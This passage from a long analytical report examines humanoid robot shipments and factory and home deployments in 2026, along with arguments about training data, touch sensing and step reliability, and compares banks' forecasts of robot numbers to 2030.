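| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

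IDC's figures are similar. Koetsier reports that about 69% of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global appears to contradict both firms. Its founder says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as commercial use, since a company that rents out dancing robots and a shop with a robot greeter are both commercial customers.

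"Data production" means recording teleoperated work for training, so a humanoid at one of these centres may be busy all day without doing anything autonomously. The recordings could still be valuable. A thousand robots each recording a thousand hours a year would produce a million hours annually, about ten times as much as Xiaomi's data set.

AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. Unitree's G1 sells mainly to researchers and schools, often in small orders. These customers don't need a robot that can handle unfamiliar objects. A rental company can rehearse a show in advance, and a laboratory may buy the robot because it wants to write the software itself.

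The service category has grown fastest. IT之家 reports that parks, shops and public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026. The Chinese company Galbot has moved a pharmacy project with the delivery firm Meituan from a pilot to daily operation. A pharmacy is a fairly demanding test because the stock changes often and the robot has to run around the clock, but its shelves and boxes are much more orderly than the contents of a kitchen.

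UBTECH, which is known for factory robots, had the largest increase in shipments, from roughly 1,000 in the first half of the year to about 3,200 in the third quarter alone. Compared with the average quarter in the first half, UBTECH accounted for about half of the industry's growth, while AgiBot's shipments were flat. Part of UBTECH's increase came from a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. Customers value these robots for their human appearance and natural conversation, neither of which helps a robot do physical chores such as loading a dishwasher.

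A rise in shipments is weak evidence that robots are becoming more general. Makers could sell twice as many humanoids without improving what the robots can do in an unfamiliar room. Robots could also become more general without a rise in shipments, because makers can send new software to robots they have already sold. If somebody trained a much better model in 2028, tens of thousands of humanoids might become more useful within weeks, assuming their hands were good enough.

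Shipments are better evidence about manufacturing. Companies can evidently build humanoids by the ten thousand. IDC puts the average price in the first half of 2026 at just under $30,000, down from about $37,000 a year earlier. But its figures for the whole of 2025, $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots, imply an average of about $24,000, so the price seems to have fallen during 2025 and then risen. That may be because expensive models made up a larger share of sales.

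Repeat orders from a business would be better evidence of usefulness than first orders, particularly if the business also published how many hours each robot worked and how many different jobs it did. The type of customer matters too. IT之家 notes that Booster Robotics, a new entrant in the top five, gets steady repeat business from developers, schools and robot competitions.

### Robots in factories

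Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids built in 2025, which would be roughly 2,000 robots, went into real-world applications, mostly small proof-of-concept projects. Even the IFR's count, which is supposed to exclude robots sold for research, includes many that do no productive work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions had bought some and that other buyers were using theirs to generate training data. She said carmakers are testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

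That remark is a little hard to reconcile with the 2,900 humanoids that went to manufacturing in the first half of 2026. If a typical factory took ten, the robots would have gone to 290 factories. Electronics plants may be taking larger batches than car plants. Many of the robots are also probably not yet on a production line, since Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said in December that manufacturing and logistics were still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家.

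BMW has the best-documented trial. In 2025, a Figure humanoid loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, and the parts went into more than 30,000 cars. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots at home* (2026) puts the robot's running time at over 1,250 hours, or perhaps six hours each working day. At that running time, the robot loaded about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. BMW says the robot did the job without incident, according to BMWBlog's *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (2026).

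These totals show endurance, which short films cannot, but not reliability, because the robot could have dropped fifty parts or five thousand while loading 90,000. They also come from BMW and Figure, which both want the trial to look successful.

In June 2026, BMW gave the newer Figure 03 a harder job. The robot has to pick unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the workers. TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026) adds that the robot has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms. Figure 03 still does one task in one hall, but it has to recognise different parts and grip them from awkward angles, while the first robot's parts arrived in a predictable way.

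**Xiaomi** publishes success rates for its own car plant. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that in July its humanoids succeeded 98% of the time at a station for fitting self-tapping nuts, compared with 99% for people, so the robots failed twice as often. At one job a minute, a robot would fail about ten times in an eight-hour shift and a person about five times. The robots succeeded 90% of the time at sorting console covers and folding storage bins. At the same pace, they would fail about once every ten minutes, which is too often for a production line to run without somebody standing nearby.

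**AgiBot** has groups of wheeled G2 robots loading and unloading machines and doing some assembly on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports AgiBot's claim that its production-line robots tell good products from bad ones with 100% success. This covers recognising products but not handling them, and a perfect score means little without the number of attempts. After 300 attempts with no mistakes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

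The set-up times are more informative. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running, then one or two weeks for each copy. That is quick enough to be useful in a factory with many identical stations, but a general-purpose robot is supposed to take on a new task without months of adaptation by engineers. AgiBot's robots are narrow robots whose set-up engineers can repeat quickly. A better measure of progress is how long the company needs to set up a station that does a different job.

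In March 2026, **Galbot** announced successful tests on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. Counterpoint Research says the tests show that Galbot's robots can adapt rapidly to a completely new workplace. But it gives no set-up time, success rate or number of robots, so we can't tell whether Galbot improved on AgiBot's four months.

**Hyundai** owns Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, probably the world's most famous humanoid robot. A senior Hyundai official said in September 2026 that Atlas was not yet in large-scale use and that Boston Dynamics was still losing money. Boston Dynamics is therefore unlikely to seek a stock listing in 2027.

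None of these companies has published figures showing that a humanoid does its factory job more cheaply than a person or an ordinary robot arm. The IFR says the obstacles to humanoids in industry include the lack of a strong business case, safety standards, and the cost of training and maintenance. Experts quoted in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) warn that humanoids may not deliver the promised efficiency gains.

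The case for buying narrow robots is often much clearer. At a Beijing conference in August, the Chinese company Robot++ showed machines that cling magnetically to steel tanks, grind the coating off the welds and test them for defects. An engineer there told Global Times that workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month to inspect a large spherical tank, while the robots take four days and need no scaffolding. This is also a sales claim, but buyers can easily see what they would be paying for.

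### NEO and other robots for the home

Some humanoids for the home aren't meant to do chores. UBTECH has started a brand called UWORLD for emotional companionship, education and entertainment. Noetix, another Chinese maker, sells a small humanoid called Bumi for less than $1,600. It can move around and interact with people, but Noetix did not design it to do housework. If such robots become popular, the number of humanoids in homes could grow very quickly without robots doing any more housework.

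People already buy large numbers of household robots that do one job well. The IFR counted almost 34.2 million consumer service robots sold in 2025, up 37% from 2024. New Market Pitch cites an IDC estimate of 32.7 million cleaning robots for the same year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

There seems to be no public count of how many NEOs 1X has delivered, but shipment data give a rough upper limit. In the first half of the year, all makers outside China, including 1X, Tesla and Figure, shipped fewer than 600 humanoids according to Smart Analytics Global, or about 1,250 according to IDC. In the third quarter, the fifth-largest maker shipped about 800 robots, and 1X wasn't among the top five. If the research firms count home robots, 1X had delivered at most about 2,000 NEOs by the end of September, and probably far fewer.

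No one who has lived with a NEO seems to have published a thorough independent review. The public currently knows the robot mainly through 1X and a few supervised press trials. In 2027, owners could start to provide the evidence from real homes that Manifold's question requires.

The most important missing number is the share of NEO's work that 1X's remote operators do. New Market Pitch, which sells market research on humanoids, describes the first home robots as part autonomous machine, part data-collection platform and part remotely assisted service. It expects useful autonomous humanoids to reach most households only in the 2030s.

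The price limits how much remote help 1X can afford to give. If an operator cost the company $20 an hour, a monthly payment of $499 would cover about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot, repairs or profit. At that rate, two hours of remotely controlled housework a day for one owner would cost 1X around $1,200 a month. The company could lose money on early customers in exchange for training data, but it couldn't do this for a million homes.

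Few companies publish a measured share of the time their robots work without teleoperation. The IFR says only that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation. An operator controls each of Tau Robotics' cleaning robots throughout, while Sunday's laundry robot, Memo, worked without teleoperation 99.8% of the time in its 20 homes.

One operator can serve at most 1/*f* robots, where *f* is the share of its working time that each robot spends under an operator's control. At Memo's 0.2%, the limit is 500 working robots, and at 10% it is ten. The practical limit is lower because several robots can need help at once. With 250 working robots like Memo, an operator would be busy half the time, so if calls came at random, about half of them would have to wait.

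The wait for an operator hardly matters when a robot is folding laundry, because Sunday's interventions last less than three minutes on average and the clothes can stay on the table for a while. But a robot that gets stuck while frying onions needs help at once, and many households cook at the same time of day. A company whose robots cook would therefore need many more operators than one whose robots fold clothes, even if both got stuck equally often.

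## Arguments about data, touch and reliability

Sunday's Memo robot can fold laundry with almost no help, but a general-purpose robot also has to cook, scrub pans and put things away. Some roboticists doubt that such a robot will exist by 2029. They argue that robots have too little data to learn from and can't feel what they are holding, and that small errors add up over a long chore.

### The 100,000-year data gap

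Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts it will happen soon. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot data set he cites contained about one year of recordings and took a little under a year to collect. At that rate, developers would need about 100,000 years to gather as much data for robots as they have for chatbots.

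Goldberg's first figure, 100,000 years, is about right and may now be a little low. Somebody who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 175 million tokens a year, at three-quarters of a word per token. At that rate, 17.5 trillion tokens would take 100,000 years, and the biggest AI models train on tens of trillions, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. But GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on only about 300 billion tokens, or 1,700 years of reading. If robots needed only that much, the gap would be nearly 60 times smaller.

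Goldberg's figure for robot data was soon out of date. A month after he published it, *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI* (Levin, 2025) announced that the data company Scale AI had completed more than 100,000 hours of collection, or over 11 years. Collection has sped up since then. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that the start-up Micro1 alone receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people who film themselves doing chores. That is roughly 220 years of video every year.

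A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. How long it takes to collect that much data depends mostly on how fast collection grows, which Goldberg's calculation leaves out.

| Assumption | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year (Goldberg) | 100,000 years |
| Micro1's rate in April 2026 | About 460 years |
| Ten companies at Micro1's rate | About 46 years |
| Ten companies that double their rate every year | About 5.5 years |
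| The same ten, if robots need a tenth of the data | About 2.5 years |

Doubling every year is a plausible assumption, since the data sets behind language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But the table is optimistic in other ways. The founder of another data company told Yang that only about half the footage he receives is usable. More importantly, Goldberg was counting recordings that pair video with a robot's motor commands, which a film of a person washing dishes doesn't include.

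Recordings that do contain them are expensive. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* reports that the start-up Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour for data from teleoperated robot arms. At $1,000 an hour, 876 million hours would cost $876 billion, but investors had put only about $10 billion into robotics in 2026 by June, when the article appeared. Companies therefore can't close the gap with teleoperation alone. Academic researchers have even less data. The largest open data set of robots doing tasks has only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

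The head of robotics data at Micro1, which sells such data, told Yang that robots need "probably billions of hours" of it. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so he and Goldberg roughly agree on the size of the problem.

### Simulation, video and robots at work

Simulators can produce experience far faster than real time. OpenAI taught a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice. That one task took more than an eighth of the years in Goldberg's gap. The robotics company Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the model could then control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn the robot's legs in half.

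Chores are harder to learn this way. A simulated robot that starts with random movements may swing at a nail millions of times without hitting it, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the robot succeeds. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers had to award points for smaller steps, such as picking up the hammer. The robot then took 50 hours to learn, but with 25 human demonstrations it took about six. So simulation reduces the need for human data but doesn't remove it.

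Simulators also get contact wrong. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Developers try to compensate by randomly varying friction and other properties in the simulator, so that the real world falls within the range the robot has practised. The Allen Institute for AI did this on a large scale, with 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 simulated environments, and a real robot could then put an apple on a plate. But the researchers left out cloth, food and fitting one part into another, which together cover much of housework.

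Video of people is more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, over a third of the gap, but he doesn't expect computers to recover precise finger movements from flat video in the foreseeable future. Some companies avoid that problem by having people wear recording devices while they work. In April 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1* described a model that learned from more than half a million hours of such recordings, with no robot data in its general training. It then needed about one hour of robot data for each task.

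GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for Generalist's previous model and 19% for a version with no general training. This strongly supports using human data. However, the averages match the separate results Generalist gives for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist also says that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on some tasks. Half a million hours is about 57 years, so the robot became very good at a few simple jobs with less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total.

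Dyna Robotics (2026) makes a similar claim for a model that learned from over a million hours of first-person video. The company says more video raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%, with no change to the task-specific training. It now talks of 10 million hours, which would still be about 1% of Goldberg's gap. A press release is weak evidence, but Dyna and Generalist both report that recordings of people can provide much of the training that Goldberg thought required recordings of robots.

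Goldberg favours collecting data from robots at work. He wants companies to combine learning with older engineering methods, such as planning a movement from geometry, so that their robots become reliable enough to sell and can then record data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, though the data is limited to packages.

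If the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 all worked 20 hours a day, they would record 876 million hours in a little over three years. But most of them have no such work to do, and a robot that repeats one job all day adds little variety to the data. Skild's chief executive calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because robots must be useful before they can collect the data that would make them useful.

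### Whether robots need that much data

People learn to do housework in far less than 100,000 years, so learning it can't inherently require as much data as language models use. Some robots now also need very little data for each new task. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese report from August 2026, describes a newer Generalist model that attempts a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. In one test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot swept with that instead. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

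Generalist compares the short demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. A short demonstration is enough because the company has already put the model through an enormous amount of training. Likewise, the 400 hours of household recordings used for π0.5 were only a small part of its training.

It is also hard to tell when a robot has done a task with little training data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* found that Physical Intelligence's video of π0.7 putting a sweet potato in an air fryer includes a training example in which a different robot opens an air fryer and puts in a bottle, which is not very different from putting in a sweet potato.

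Goldberg's estimate of 100,000 years is a poor guide to when robots will arrive, because it assumes that data will always be collected at the same rate and that robots need as much of it as chatbots. Developers do seem to need more varied data than they have, judging by their own tests with more homes and tasks. By 2029 they could plausibly collect enough for a robot to do a fixed list of chores, but probably not enough for it to do whatever its owner asks.

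### Why Brooks thinks robots need touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that collecting more video won't help if video leaves out something essential. Figure and Tesla had recently announced plans to train humanoids on videos of people's hands. Such videos show where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip.

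Human hands have about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several matches and needed about four times as long, although she could still see her hands and feel forces in the rest of her fingers.

Brooks also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to prepare the data. Speech recognition typically begins by dividing sound into frequency bands, a technique that came from work on telephones, where engineers had learned which parts of the signal a listener needs. There is no comparable tradition of recording touch, storing it and playing it back to another person, so nobody knows which parts of a touch signal matter. Brooks concludes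 that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

Scientific American contrasts this with a March 2025 statement by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that useful humanoids were a "few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Huang sells chips to companies that build humanoids and Brooks sells robots on wheels.

The match experiment is weaker evidence against robots than it first seems, because the woman did light the match, and Manifold's criteria allow a household robot to take up to five times as long as a person. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a robot trained on video has never had.

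### What robots can do with and without touch

The "Robot Olympics" is some evidence against Brooks, since Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in about half of their attempts without any sense of force. Laundry is weaker evidence, since it depends less on touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who devised the challenges, as explaining that towels and T-shirts need little force or finger control, that a camera can show whether the grip is good, and that an error of a centimetre or more does no harm. Doors are harder, and The Spokesman-Review reports that robots still struggle with those on fridges and washing machines because they can't gauge how hard to pull or twist.

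Several groups measured the value of touch directly in 2026. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), the Toyota Research Institute used the same demonstrations and the same kind of network, and changed only the sensors. On three tasks that involve a lot of contact, adding wrist cameras raised the success rate by 18 to 28 percentage points, while adding cheap touch sensors to the fingers instead raised it by 32 to 60.

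*Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports 26% success with vision alone and 70% with touch added, averaged over five tasks that included screwing in a light bulb. Each task had only ten trials, and some scores, such as 47%, are impossible if each trial is scored as a pass or a fail. The exact figures therefore deserve less weight than the size of the gap. The researchers also chose tasks where touch was likely to help, so the results show that touch matters for some jobs but not how much housework depends on it.

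Brooks's point about preparing the data also has some support. *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) reports that adding touch to π0.5 through a standard image-processing network reduced its success at screwing in a light bulb from 28% to 16%, apparently because the extra signals interfered with the model's processing. With a method designed for touch, average success on five tasks rose from 28.2% to 62.8%.

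However, researchers found working methods within about a year of his essay, not ten. *SimpleTouch* (October 2026) reported an average of 77.5% on six tasks after 50 demonstrations of each. The robot's control model had no earlier training with touch and relied on a separate network that had already learned to interpret touch signals. Developers can evidently reuse touch data to some extent, which is the beginning of the tradition Brooks says is missing.

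The best reply to Brooks is *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026). The paper trained a model with both vision and touch, then trained a vision-only model to imitate it. On four real tasks, the second model succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary vision-only model. In simulation it reached 77.5%, close to the 79.5% for the model with touch. If this holds more widely, a household robot could benefit from touch without carrying sensors that wear out and need maintenance.

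Brooks may therefore be right that developers need touch data, but wrong that this rules out dexterous robots for a decade. He also writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. This objection is harder to answer, because better training can't fix worn fingers. Figure's newest humanoid, which has touch sensors in its hands, is already at BMW's factory, and a few years of work there would show whether the hands last. A home robot could use simple grippers instead, as Physical Intelligence's robots do, but it would be unable to do some chores.

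### How small errors add up

The calculation for Figure's dishwasher film works for any chore. If a robot succeeds at each of *n* independent steps with probability *p*, and one failure spoils the chore, its chance of finishing is

P = p^n.

To find how reliable each step must be, turn this around:

p = P^(1/n).

For 95% success over 20 steps, *p* must be 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.74%, so the robot can fail only about one step in 390. In the next table, every chore has 20 steps and the household asks for ten chores a day.

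| Chores finished | Success needed at each step | Failed chores |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (Figure's rate in unfamiliar homes) | 97.1% | 4 or 5 a day |
| 80% | 98.9% | 2 a day |
| 95% | 99.74% | 1 every 2 days |
| 99% | 99.95% | 1 every 10 days |
| 99.9% | 99.995% | 1 every 100 days |

A robot that meets Manifold's 95% threshold would still fail every other day. To fail only once in 100 days, it would have to make about 50 times fewer mistakes per step.

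This is why impressive videos appear long before dependable products. A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps could complete the task in Figure's dishwasher video in about two attempts, but an owner who wants chores done successfully 95% of the time could trust it only with chores of about five steps.

### Recovering from mistakes

A good robot notices that it has dropped a sock and picks it up, so one failed step need not spoil the chore. If the robot repairs a share *r* of its failures, the success rate for each step becomes

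p + (1 − p)r.

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps but can't recover from mistakes would finish a 20-step chore only 36% of the time. If it could retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step would work 99.75% of the time. It would then finish the chore 95% of the time, which is enough to pass Manifold's test.

Generalist gives examples of such recoveries. When a robot knocked a washer out of position in its gripper, it might put the washer down and pick it up again, push it against a slot to turn it, or pass it to the other hand. The company reports that its robots serviced more than 200 robot vacuums in a row and packed 1,800 blocks in a row without help. At a 99% success rate per attempt, a robot would complete 200 in a row only about 13% of the time, so either the true rate is higher or the company picked a good run. The run of 1,800 blocks is harder to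 explain by luck and implies a failure rate that is probably below 0.2%, though packing blocks is one of the simplest jobs a robot can do.

A second attempt helps less when it is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. A robot whose cameras can't see a clear glass will miss it every time. Some mistakes, such as dropping the glass or burning the onions, can't be undone. Generalist also warns that improvisation can be a liability, since an unexpected movement may have consequences the owner doesn't want.

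Failures can also cluster by home. A robot might work perfectly in 19 homes out of 20 and fail at everything in the last one, perhaps because the kitchen is too dark. It would succeed at 95% of steps on average and also finish 95% of 20-step chores, rather than the 36% expected if steps failed independently. A buyer couldn't tell from the average in a company's trials which kind of home they have.

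### Extending the trend to 2029

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) provides the fullest recent data on the pace of improvement. Playground sells robot evaluations and combines the results of many tests into an index. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026. Three months later, it was 43%.

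Most of the latest jump in the index came from two general language models released within eight days of each other, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They control robots by writing code and now rank above every model built specifically for robots, but they are still slow and expensive. In one benchmark with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task.

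Playground projects that a year from now the best model will finish about a quarter of those hardest tasks if progress continues at the pace of the past two years, or about nine in ten if it continues at the pace since September.

A success rate can't rise above 100%, so a straight line is a bad way to extend these projections. A common alternative is to assume that the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by the same factor *g* every year:

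p(t)/(1 − p(t)) = g^t × p(0)/(1 − p(0)).

Today's odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A rise to 25% in a year multiplies those odds by three, and a rise to 90% multiplies them by 81.

| Pace | Growth in odds per year | Success at the end of 2029 | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past two years | 3 times | About 77% | 2031 |
| Since September 2026 | 81 times | Over 99.9% | Early 2028 |

The 2029 deadline falls between the two dates, so the answer depends on which pace continues. The faster pace is based on less than three months of data. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their language models specifically to control robots. If so, part of the jump may be a one-time gain. Playground's data also show that models designed for robots are still improving at the slower pace. In June, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* found no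 clear winner on three leaderboards, and π0.5, then more than a year old, ranked second on one of them.

The odds may also stop growing steadily as the success rate rises, because developers tend to fix common failures first and the rare ones that remain take longer to find, as Waymo discovered. Benchmarks don't contain all of those rare failures. Mediafax's *O nouă meserie în era AI*, which relays a CNN report from April 2026, says that humanoids succeed at nearly 100% of tasks in controlled settings but only 70% to 80% of the time at folding a T-shirt in a home.

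Robots can still improve quickly at a single chore when a company concentrates on it. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that in February a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's ran by itself 92% of the time. By autumn, Sunday's Memo robot was doing laundry in homes by itself 99.8% of the time. These were different robots doing different laundry, however.

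A forecast can depend as much on its starting point as on the pace of progress it assumes. In April 2026, the same month Generalist published its unbroken runs, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) presented tests of four freely available models on a single robot arm. The best model picked up and placed objects at 5% of human speed and needed a person's help about every four minutes.

Even if a robot were reliable enough, it would take a long test to show it. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, complains that researchers still judge most robots on 25 attempts or fewer, almost always without stating the uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, after *N* attempts with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*N*, so a robot with a perfect score on 25 attempts could still fail 12% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a similar reason for not reporting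 99% reliability on software tasks, where testing is much cheaper. METR, which measures what AI models can do, expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trend at 50% and 80%, but for software, not robots.

To show that a robot finishes 99.9% of its chores, a company would need it to complete about 3,000 in a row. At ten chores a day, that would take 300 days in one home or three days in a hundred homes. Testing in a hundred homes would give better evidence because it would cover more varied conditions, such as dark kitchens.

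## Forecasts of robot numbers, and the limits on production and adoption

Even if a company shows that its robot is reliable, factories still have to build it in large numbers, and customers have to find it worth the price. Banks have published most of the forecasts of how fast this will happen. Their forecasts for 2030 range from about 250,000 to 1.2 million humanoids a year, and the banks expect most of those robots to do narrow jobs.

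### How a bank forecasts robot numbers

Banks often base their forecasts on the number of jobs that robots could do. In *Humanoid Robot*, a Goldman Sachs report for investors, Du and Isayama (2024) counted the workers in car manufacturing, coal mining, hazardous chemicals, disaster rescue and nuclear maintenance. They assumed that robots would replace 5% to 15% of these workers, which gave a demand of 1.1 million to 3.5 million robots. They called this a sensitivity test, and they had no data showing that the share would be 5% rather than 1%. Coal mining accounts for about 45% of the total, although humanoids today work mostly in laboratories, on stages and in shops.

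The next step is to compare a robot's price with the wages it saves. In symbols, the payback period in years is

T = P / (qW − R),

where *P* is the price, *W* is a worker's yearly pay, *R* is the robot's yearly running cost and *q* is how many workers' output it matches. Du and Isayama assumed that a robot would be twice as efficient as a person. With *q* = 2, a $150,000 robot that costs $10,000 a year to run and replaces workers on $30,000 pays for itself in three years. With *q* = 0.5, which is generous to most of today's humanoids, it takes 30 years.

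On their assumptions, humanoids would start to pay for themselves in factories between 2024 and 2027, and in homes between 2028 and 2031. The factory period ends in about a year, and no company has yet published proof that its humanoids pay for themselves.

Finally, the bank assumes a curve for how quickly customers buy. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* expects slow adoption until the mid-2030s and much faster adoption after that, with more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050. In *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy*, Jonas and Zhong (2025) explain that the bank also multiplies the world's 4 billion workers by $10,000 each to get a potential market of $40 trillion. Jonas warned of "false precision" in such scenarios, and he was right, because neither number is based on observations of robots at work. Zhong thought it might take another five or ten years, until 2030 to 2035, before families would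 want a robot at home.

### Morgan Stanley's revisions

At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley predicted that China would ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It doubled the forecast to 28,000 in January, according to The Next Web (2026), and raised it to 50,000 in June, as Chen reported in *China’s robot rush* (2026). Its forecast for 2030 rose from 262,000 to 446,000 a year. NDTV (2026) reports that these figures count only robots sold to customers, not prototypes or robots that a company builds for its own use.

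To get from 50,000 in 2026 to 446,000 in 2030, shipments must multiply every year by

(446,000 / 50,000)^(1/4) ≈ 1.73.

The previous forecasts, 28,000 and 262,000, implied growth of 1.75 times a year. The bank raised both by similar proportions and left the growth rate almost unchanged, which has the same effect as moving the whole curve one year earlier. Its analysts saw that 2026 was going better than they had expected, but they didn't conclude that growth would be faster afterwards.

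Shipping one million a year by 2029 would take growth of (1,000,000 / 50,000)^(1/3) ≈ 2.71 times a year.

| Year | Morgan Stanley's path for China | Path to one million in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 86,000 | 136,000 |
| 2028 | 149,000 | 368,000 |
| 2029 | 258,000 | 1,000,000 |

The faster path is conceivable. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, a fourfold increase each year. But Denain and Rivière, who also wrote Epoch AI's review of robot tasks, call this growth anomalous. It started from a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. If production kept doubling every six months, companies would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031. For sales to grow 2.7 times a year until 2029, many customers would have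 to start buying humanoids for the work the robots do.

### How the forecasts compare

Other forecasters disagree with Morgan Stanley and with each other. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Bank of America's figures, and *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (The Standard) reports J.P. Morgan's. Two research firms, IDC and Interact Analysis, give their numbers in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) and *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), respectively. Goldman Sachs expected nearly all the robots in its base case to go to industry.

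| Forecaster | Published | Covers | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2024 | World | Over 250,000 in 2030 |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | World | 1.2 million in 2030 |
| IDC | April 2026 | World | Over 510,000 in 2030 |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | World | Over 700,000 in 2035 |
| Morgan Stanley | June 2026 | China | 446,000 in 2030 |
| J.P. Morgan | November 2026 | US production | 300,000 to 400,000 in 2030 |

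If Morgan Stanley is right about China and J.P. Morgan is right about the US, the two countries together will make at least 746,000 humanoids in 2030. That is well above IDC's figure for the whole world, and more than Interact Analysis expects in 2035. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), the banks' numbers don't obviously describe the same industry.

Companies shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and a fourth quarter like the third would bring the year's total to about 54,000. Goldman Sachs predicted 51,000 in February, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026), which looks very close. Bank of America predicted 90,000, which looks far too high unless it counts robots that others leave out. Starting from 54,000 and growing at the 86% a year that Lichtenberg quotes, Bank of America's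 2030 forecast would be about 650,000 instead of 1.2 million.

Bank of America also relied on a projection that warehouses, car plants and other factories would take 72% of humanoid installations by 2027. Manufacturing and logistics took about 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026.

The Metaculus forecasters who expected about 3.5 million humanoids for domestic tasks to be sold before 2031 were more optimistic than any of these banks. Even Bank of America's forecast adds up to about 2.4 million humanoids of every kind between 2026 and 2030. Some of the Metaculus forecasters may have had cheap companion robots in mind. Their estimate looks much too high for robots that do housework.

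### What the banks stand to gain

Goldman Sachs states in its report that it does business, or seeks to, with the companies it covers. Its analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including investment banking revenue, although Du certifies that her pay isn't tied to specific recommendations. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast in June, it named the parts maker Leaderdrive as a key beneficiary and raised its target price for the shares, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026). J.P. Morgan also lists Leaderdrive among its favourites.

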